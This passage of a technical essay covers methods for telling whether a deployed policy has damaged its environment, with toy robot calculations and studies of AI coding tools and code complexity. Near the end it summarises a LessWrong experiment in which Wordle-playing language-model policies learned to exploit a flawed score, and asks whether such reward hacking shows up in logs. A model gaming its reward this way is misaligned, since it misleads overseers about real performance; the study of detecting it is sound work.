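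Recent papers on remaining life acknowledge this problem. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026) cautions that its forecast is only approximate when damage accumulates with load but life is measured in calendar time and the future load is unknown. *Real-Time State-of-Health Estimation and Online Degradation Prognosis from Partial Battery Discharge* (2026) warns that early predictions of battery life may become invalid when usage changes. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) reports that researchers have tested many forecasting methods only under fixed or narrowly defined operating conditions.

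*Physics-informed mixture of experts network for interpretable battery degradation trajectory computation* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of battery capacity under changed use. The study used data from 77 batteries that went through 20 identical cycles before their loads changed. The charging current then changed at random every five cycles for 55 of the batteries, and the other 22 received fixed new combinations of charging and discharging currents. The study's model uses measurements from a single cycle and the planned future load to predict a battery's capacity over the following cycles. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.38 and 0.39 for two general-purpose forecasting networks.

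The three models differ in other ways, but another test suggests that the future load was important. When Huang and colleagues replaced the component that uses the future load with an ordinary network, accuracy on these batteries fell significantly. Even with the future load, forecasts for these batteries were off by about 3 percent on average, compared with about 0.5 percent for batteries whose use never changed. With only a fifth of the training data, these errors rose to 5.3 and 1.1 percent.

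The model received the future load as an input, and Huang and colleagues concede that future conditions are hard to predict in practice. With a learned policy, the load depends on the policy's actions. If the policy responds to a weakening battery by drawing more current, the analyst can't forecast the load before forecasting the damage. A simulation would have to alternate between the two, using the battery's predicted condition to choose the next action and then using that action to update the condition.

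Forecasts also get worse when a part ages faster than any in the training data. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), one test battery fell to 90 percent health by cycle 100, while the fastest-ageing training battery took 214 cycles, and every method made larger errors on the test battery. In *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), a standard model trained on recommissioned batteries had an error of 1.20 on recommissioned batteries, 2.85 on regular ones and 3.10 on second-life ones. The paper's own model was less sensitive to such differences. A policy much harsher than its predecessors is likely to cause the same problem, and good forecasts matter most for such a policy.

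### What each forecast has to know beforehand

The methods differ in the data they require and in what the analyst has to assume:

| Method | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Returns and action probabilities from a log that covers the new policy's actions | Past performance determines how performance will change |
| Surrogates alone | Early and late outcomes from the past, and a short trial | Early measurements carry the action's whole effect |
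| LOPE | Late outcomes for every action the new policy might take | Surrogacy holds, or the model gets the differences between actions right |
| SLEV | Full histories of earlier policies, and a short trial | Similar early states lead to similar returns |
| SLED | Full histories of earlier policies, and a short trial | A few parameters describe how the new policy changes the dynamics |
| Softer surrogates | Full histories under the old policy, and a short trial | The same early record implies the same expected future under both policies |
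| Health indicator | Repeated measurements of the part, and the future load | The indicator, the damage per unit of load and the threshold are right |

A health indicator can also serve as the early measurement in a short trial. Suppose the operator runs the harsher policy on the motor for ten days. The share of short-circuited turns should rise by about 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 under the old policy, while the motor works as well as before. With the same random variation as above, the measured rise could easily be 0.16 points higher or lower, so the forecast of remaining life would range from about 81 to 165 days. This range is wide, but all of it is well below the 290 days that would have remained under the old policy. The trial itself uses up about a twelfth of the life the motor had left when the trial began.

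The trial reveals only damage that the indicator measures. If heavy loads also crack the motor's shaft, the windings could look healthy until the shaft breaks. The operator has to know which part is likely to fail, or measure several parts. For codebases and groups of users, operators would also have to find the indicator level at which the system stops working.

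## Finding the cause of a decline in a running system

A deployed system's returns may fall because the policy has damaged the environment, because the environment has aged on its own, because the policy lacks skill, or by chance.

Enough days of data can rule out bad luck as the cause of a fall in returns. If chance gives each day's return a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 days has a standard error of 0.2, so a fall of 2 in that average is almost certainly real. But more days of data don't help distinguish between the other explanations. The toy robot's returns fall by 1 percent a day when it always runs, and corroding motors or a policy that gets worse as it learns could produce the same record.

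### The swap test

The following numbers are an illustration. Two robots have worked for 50 days, and each now earns about 5.45 a day. Age alone has taken 10 percent of both robots' returns. The first robot has run every day, which has left its motors with 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent, of their capacity. The second causes no wear but is clumsy, and it earned only 6.05 when it was new. Today's returns are therefore

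10 × 0.9 × 0.605 ≈ 5.45 and 6.05 × 0.9 ≈ 5.45

To find out which robot has suffered damage, the owner puts the same walking policy on both:

| Policy | New robot | Robot that ran | Clumsy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Walking | 8.00 | 4.36 | 7.20 |

Any difference in the second row comes from the machines. The clumsy robot retains 7.20/8, or 90 percent, of a new robot's value, and the loss is all due to age because this robot causes no wear. The other robot retains 4.36/8, or 54.5 percent. Dividing by 0.9 to remove the effect of age leaves 60.5 percent, so wear has reduced its value by 39.5 percent. Dividing each robot's own return by the condition of its machine gives what its policy would earn on a new robot, which is 6.05 for the clumsy robot and 10 for the worn one. A better policy would immediately raise the clumsy robot's return to as much as 9. The worn robot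 already has the policy that earns the most per day, so it needs new motors instead.

Both robots earn about 4.55 less than the 10 that a new robot earns by running. Dividing this shortfall among the causes depends on the order of subtraction. For the robot that ran, age accounts for 1.00 if the owner subtracts it first and for 0.61 if the owner subtracts wear first. Logarithms remove the dependence on order, because they turn the product into a sum. With ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.605 = −0.503, the shares are:

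| Cause | Robot that ran | Clumsy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 17% | 17% |
| Damage | 83% | 0% |
| Skill | 0% | 83% |

This calculation assumes that the causes' effects multiply, so wear reduces every policy's return by the same fraction. The owner can check this by running the clumsy policy on the worn robot, where it should earn 6.05 × 0.545 = 3.29. If it earns 5 instead, perhaps because it moves too slowly to need full power, no single set of shares is correct, and the owner must report the damage separately for each test policy.

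The test also assumes that the robots were alike when new and aged equally. With the same daily noise as before, one test day on each robot measures the difference of 2.84 with a standard error of 1.41, and eight days reduce the error to 0.5. Walking suits the test because it adds no wear, whereas eight days of running would reduce each robot's remaining capacity by almost 8 percent.

### Comparison units

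Operators often can't swap policies, for example because each machine accepts only its own controller. They can instead compare the affected units with similar ones that the policy has never touched. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the untouched units from the change in the affected ones:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (untouched after − untouched before)

Suppose that 20 robots have walked for 50 days and each earns 7.20 a day. Ten of them then run for 50 days while the others keep walking, and all 20 lose another 10 percent to aging. The walking robots now earn 6.48 and the running ones 4.90. The estimated effect of running is −2.30 − (−0.72) = −1.58 a day, a loss of 24 percent relative to the walking robots. This understates the damage to the motors, which is 39.5 percent, because running earns more per day than walking does with the same motors. If all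 20 robots walk for the final measurement, the running group earns 3.92, which is 60.5 percent of 6.48 and gives the correct loss. The comparison should therefore use the condition of the environment, measured with a fixed test policy or a health indicator.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy. If the owner had only the robots in a damp warehouse run, the calculation would count the extra corrosion from the damp as an effect of running. Analysts usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the policy was introduced, but such groups can still diverge later for other reasons.

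In a staggered rollout, units receive the policy at different times, so those that have it can be compared with those still waiting. The different start times also help separate the effects of long use from those of newer software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its developers to double their output with AI, recommends staggered rollouts for this reason.

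Lasting damage creates a trap here. The traditional regression for such data, called two-way fixed effects, also compares newly affected units with ones that received the policy earlier. Suppose one robot starts running on day 1 and another on day 51. Between days 50 and 100 both lose 39.5 percent of their capacity to wear, so this comparison finds no damage at all. Newer methods avoid it. The imputation method fits a model only to observations from before a unit's adoption or from units that never adopted:

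Ŷᵢₜ = unit effectᵢ + month effectₜ + adjustment for other characteristics

It then predicts what each affected unit would have looked like without the policy and averages the differences between the actual and predicted values.

### Cursor and code complexity

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used this method to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They searched GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, for Cursor configuration files and dated each project's adoption from its first such file. They found 806 open-source projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming language and had a similar history of activity. They measured both groups monthly from January 2024 to August 2025.

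A program called SonarQube counted warnings about possible faults and scored each project's cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard its code is to understand. He and colleagues estimated the effects in several ways, including the imputation method and one by the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna:

| Outcome | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | +53.6% |
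| Warnings | +30.3% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | −3.8% (not significant) |

In the main analysis, which uses imputation, the two groups' trends did not differ significantly before adoption. The increase in lines added was large in the first month and gone after two months, but warnings and complexity stayed high. One would expect this pattern if a brief burst of work had caused lasting damage.

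The second method shows no such damage. He and colleagues suggest it lacks statistical power, because it analyses each month's adopters separately and many of these groups have fewer than 100 projects. Low power can't be the whole explanation, because the 95 percent confidence interval for complexity, about −23 to +20 percent, excludes the main estimate of 41.6 percent. The methods also adjust differently for characteristics such as project size. Imputation uses values from after adoption, which Cursor may itself have changed, while the second method uses only values from before adoption. He and colleagues say they cannot settle the disagreement, and they advise caution about the findings on quality.

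The complexity score is a total for the whole project, so it tends to rise as the project grows. Another analysis, which accounted for this growth, found that adopting Cursor raised complexity by 9 percent and had no significant effect on warnings, so much of the apparent decline comes from having more code. Greater complexity was also associated with fewer lines added the following month, but by these estimates it would have to rise by roughly 300 percent to cancel Cursor's boost. He and colleagues think it likely that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Higher complexity may not hurt later agents much either, since it barely predicted their success in SlopCodeBench.

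In a follow-up, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, an overlapping team (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied agents that submit whole sets of changes by themselves. They estimated that complexity rose by 35 percent in projects where such an agent was the first visible AI tool and by 43 percent in projects that already used an AI editor. In the second group, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the agent's first contribution, an increase the agent can't have caused. Agarwal and colleagues see no sustained difference in earlier trends but call these early signs concerning.

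Evidence on the structure of whole programs is more reassuring. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) compared 74 Java projects that had adopted AI agents with 77 that had not. They counted architectural smells, which are structural faults such as two packages that depend on each other. The number of smells barely changed (+1.1 percent), while the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7 percent, even though nobody had removed any faults. The follow-up covered only six months, and Larsen and Moghaddam say that smells may yet catch up with the growth in code.

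Average effects can also hide differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split the follow-up's projects by whether they had shared instruction files for AI tools. Where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53 percent without such files and by 27 percent with them. Teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully, so the paper treats the result as a hypothesis. Having a configuration file clearly does not guarantee simple code, because every adopter in the Cursor study had one. The researchers had used those files to identify adopters.

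### Switching policies back and forth

An operator with only one system can alternate between two policies and compare their average returns, a design called a switchback experiment. Early versions alternated the diets of dairy cows, and online marketplaces now use the design to compare pricing or matching rules. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) explains how the comparison goes wrong when one policy's effects carry over into the other's turn. For example, a ride-hailing rule that sends the nearest driver may do unusually well just after a switch because the previous rule left drivers in good positions.

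With such carryover, halving the error of a standard switchback takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Discarding the observations just after each switch, known as a burn-in period, almost restores the normal rate. The proof assumes that the effect of an action fades in proportion to

exp(−time since the action / t_mix)

where t_mix is a finite constant. Hu and Wager note that this excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

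For the toy robot, the effect of a run never fades. Suppose a new robot alternates running and walking for 50 days, ignoring age. Its running days average 8.89 and its walking days 7.04, so running appears better by 1.85 a day. But a robot that runs on all 50 days averages 7.90, and one that always walks averages 8.00. The experiment ranks the policies wrongly because both use the same motors, so damage from running lowers both averages. A burn-in period doesn't help because the motors are just as worn after it.

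Other versions of the design have the same weakness. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) requires the experimenter to decide beforehand how long carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) includes a test for carryover, but its test of the policy's total effect is valid only if the assumed carryover length is right. No finite length is right for permanent wear, so an operator who suspects lasting damage should keep each policy on its own set of machines.

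### Change points and copies

The timing of a decline is weaker evidence, but it requires only one system. Change-point detection looks for when data start to behave differently. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to distinguish the most recent rewards from those in the window just before. If the network can tell them apart well enough, the method places a change at the boundary between the windows. It then estimates how much an action's value differs between the old and new environments under the same policy, which is the logic of the swap test.

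The method attributes a shift in rewards to the environment because it assumes that the policy has stayed the same, but a policy that is still learning also changes its own rewards. The tests also used abrupt changes in friction and joint damping, which are easier to detect than gradual wear. When the toy robot runs every day, its rewards average 9.80 and 9.32 over two successive five-day windows. With a daily standard deviation of 1, the standard error of this difference is 0.63, so the decline can't be distinguished from noise. Two 25-day windows average 8.89 and 6.91, with a standard error of 0.28. This makes the decline clear, but only after 50 days, and the operator can't tell from this comparison when it began.

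Knowing the exact date a decline began doesn't prove what caused it. If the robot switches from walking to running, its return first jumps from 8 to 10, and damage then shows up as a downward slope in a record that had been flat. The same slope would appear if someone had moved the robot to a damp building that day. Shimizu and colleagues mention a procedure that tests logged data for stationarity and locates change points, but the test can show only that something changed.

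In a simulator, researchers can copy the environment just before deployment, run the new policy in one copy and the reference policy in the other, and then give both copies the same test. This measures damage as defined, if the simulator models the wear correctly. For codebases, researchers don't need a simulator because they can copy the repository itself, as in Pan and colleagues' test.

### Several policies in one environment

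When an operator compares policies, each unit in the comparison must be unaffected by what happens to the others. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) states this as an assumption of no spillover, and notes that practitioners group individuals into clusters to limit spillover between them. Two coding agents in the same repository violate the assumption. If one writes a confusing function that the other has to use, both slow down, and a comparison between them underestimates the damage. The operator can instead assign policies to whole repositories, or to whole warehouses for robots, but then has far fewer units to compare.

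Policies can also cause damage jointly. Suppose a motor tolerates heavy use by either of two policies but loses 10 percent of its capacity if both use it heavily on the same day. Removing either policy would prevent the whole loss, so an operator who tests removing one at a time would attribute 10 percent to each, or 20 percent in total. To detect the interaction, the operator needs to compare four groups of motors, used by both policies, only the first, only the second, and neither. The comparison shows how much capacity would be saved by removing one or both policies, but dividing the loss between them requires a convention. One convention averages the loss each policy adds over the two orders in which they could have been introduced, which attributes 5 percent to each.

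### No untouched unit left

Untouched software projects are becoming rare. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces of coding agents in at least 72 percent of projects created after August 2025, compared with 26 percent of older ones. Some of the remaining projects probably use agents without leaving traces. Larsen and Moghaddam correct for hidden use with

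true effect ≈ observed effect / (1 − c)

where c is the share of comparison projects that secretly use the tool. With their estimate of 8.9 percent, the correction is small. If c were 72 percent, it would multiply both the effect and its standard error by about 3.6.

Randomised experiments face the same shortage. In early 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent slower. It began a new experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. This time, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent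 for new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. It considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. The experiment measured speed, but a study of damage would meet the same reluctance if it needed developers to work without AI.

Differences in use can partly replace an untouched comparison group. Suppose that after 50 days, some robots in a fleet have run 20 times and the rest 50 times. In a walking test, the first group scores 5.89 and the second 4.36. The ratio is 0.74, or 0.99³⁰, so each of the 30 extra runs lowers the score by 1 percent. Extending this back to zero runs gives 7.20, the estimated score of a robot that has aged 50 days without running. The calculation assumes that each run does the same damage and that heavily used robots don't differ in other ways, such as working in damper buildings.

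Old versions of code are still available, so an operator can have the same agent attempt the same task on last year's version and on today's. But because the project has usually grown in the meantime, the result mixes the effects of damage with those of size.

### Attribution from logs alone

Logs help most when something other than the environment's condition, ideally chance, determined what the policy did. If a robot always runs, its owner can't use the log to separate wear from age, even with OPEN. If a fleet of robots has run on random days, the owner can compare robots that ran more with those that ran less.

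Choosing at random each day whether a robot does a run produces little variation between robots in the total number of runs. After 100 days with a 20 percent chance of a run each day, the standard deviation is only 4 runs. With the usual daily noise and one walking test per robot, estimating the loss per run to within 0.2 percentage points then takes about 370 robots. If half the fleet never runs and the other half runs 40 times, the average is still 20 runs, but about 16 robots are enough.

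*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment on whether one can tell from logs that a new policy is harmful as well as different. The experiment used a small language model that plays the word game Wordle. Some policies had learned to exploit a flawed score. The strongest of these solved 64.5 percent of games, compared with 53.0 percent for the model it started from, but did worse on a measure that also rewards solving them quickly. The author then tried to recognise such policies from the logs of an honest player.

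Importance weights were useless for the exploiting policies because almost none of the logged games resembled theirs. They were nearly as useless for the best honest policy, which had also moved far from the logged behaviour. None of six diagnostic statistics was specific to exploitation. A simpler measure looked more promising, namely the share of a policy's actions that the logging policy had taken only as rare exploration. This share was at most 5 percent for harmless policies, 12 percent for an incompetent one and 15 to 16 percent for those that exploited the score. The author calls this a candidate pattern rather than a detector, since the study used a single training seed and included no harmless policy with unusual preferences.

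The experiment concerned a flawed score, but a worn environment poses the same difficulty. A log can show that a new policy would behave differently from the old one, but the difference may be better or worse for the machine. The drift measured from logs is also at best a lower limit on the real drift. Zaichyk shows that when a monitor observes an environment through a fixed channel, such as a sensor or a summary statistic, the measured change can be smaller than the real one but never larger.
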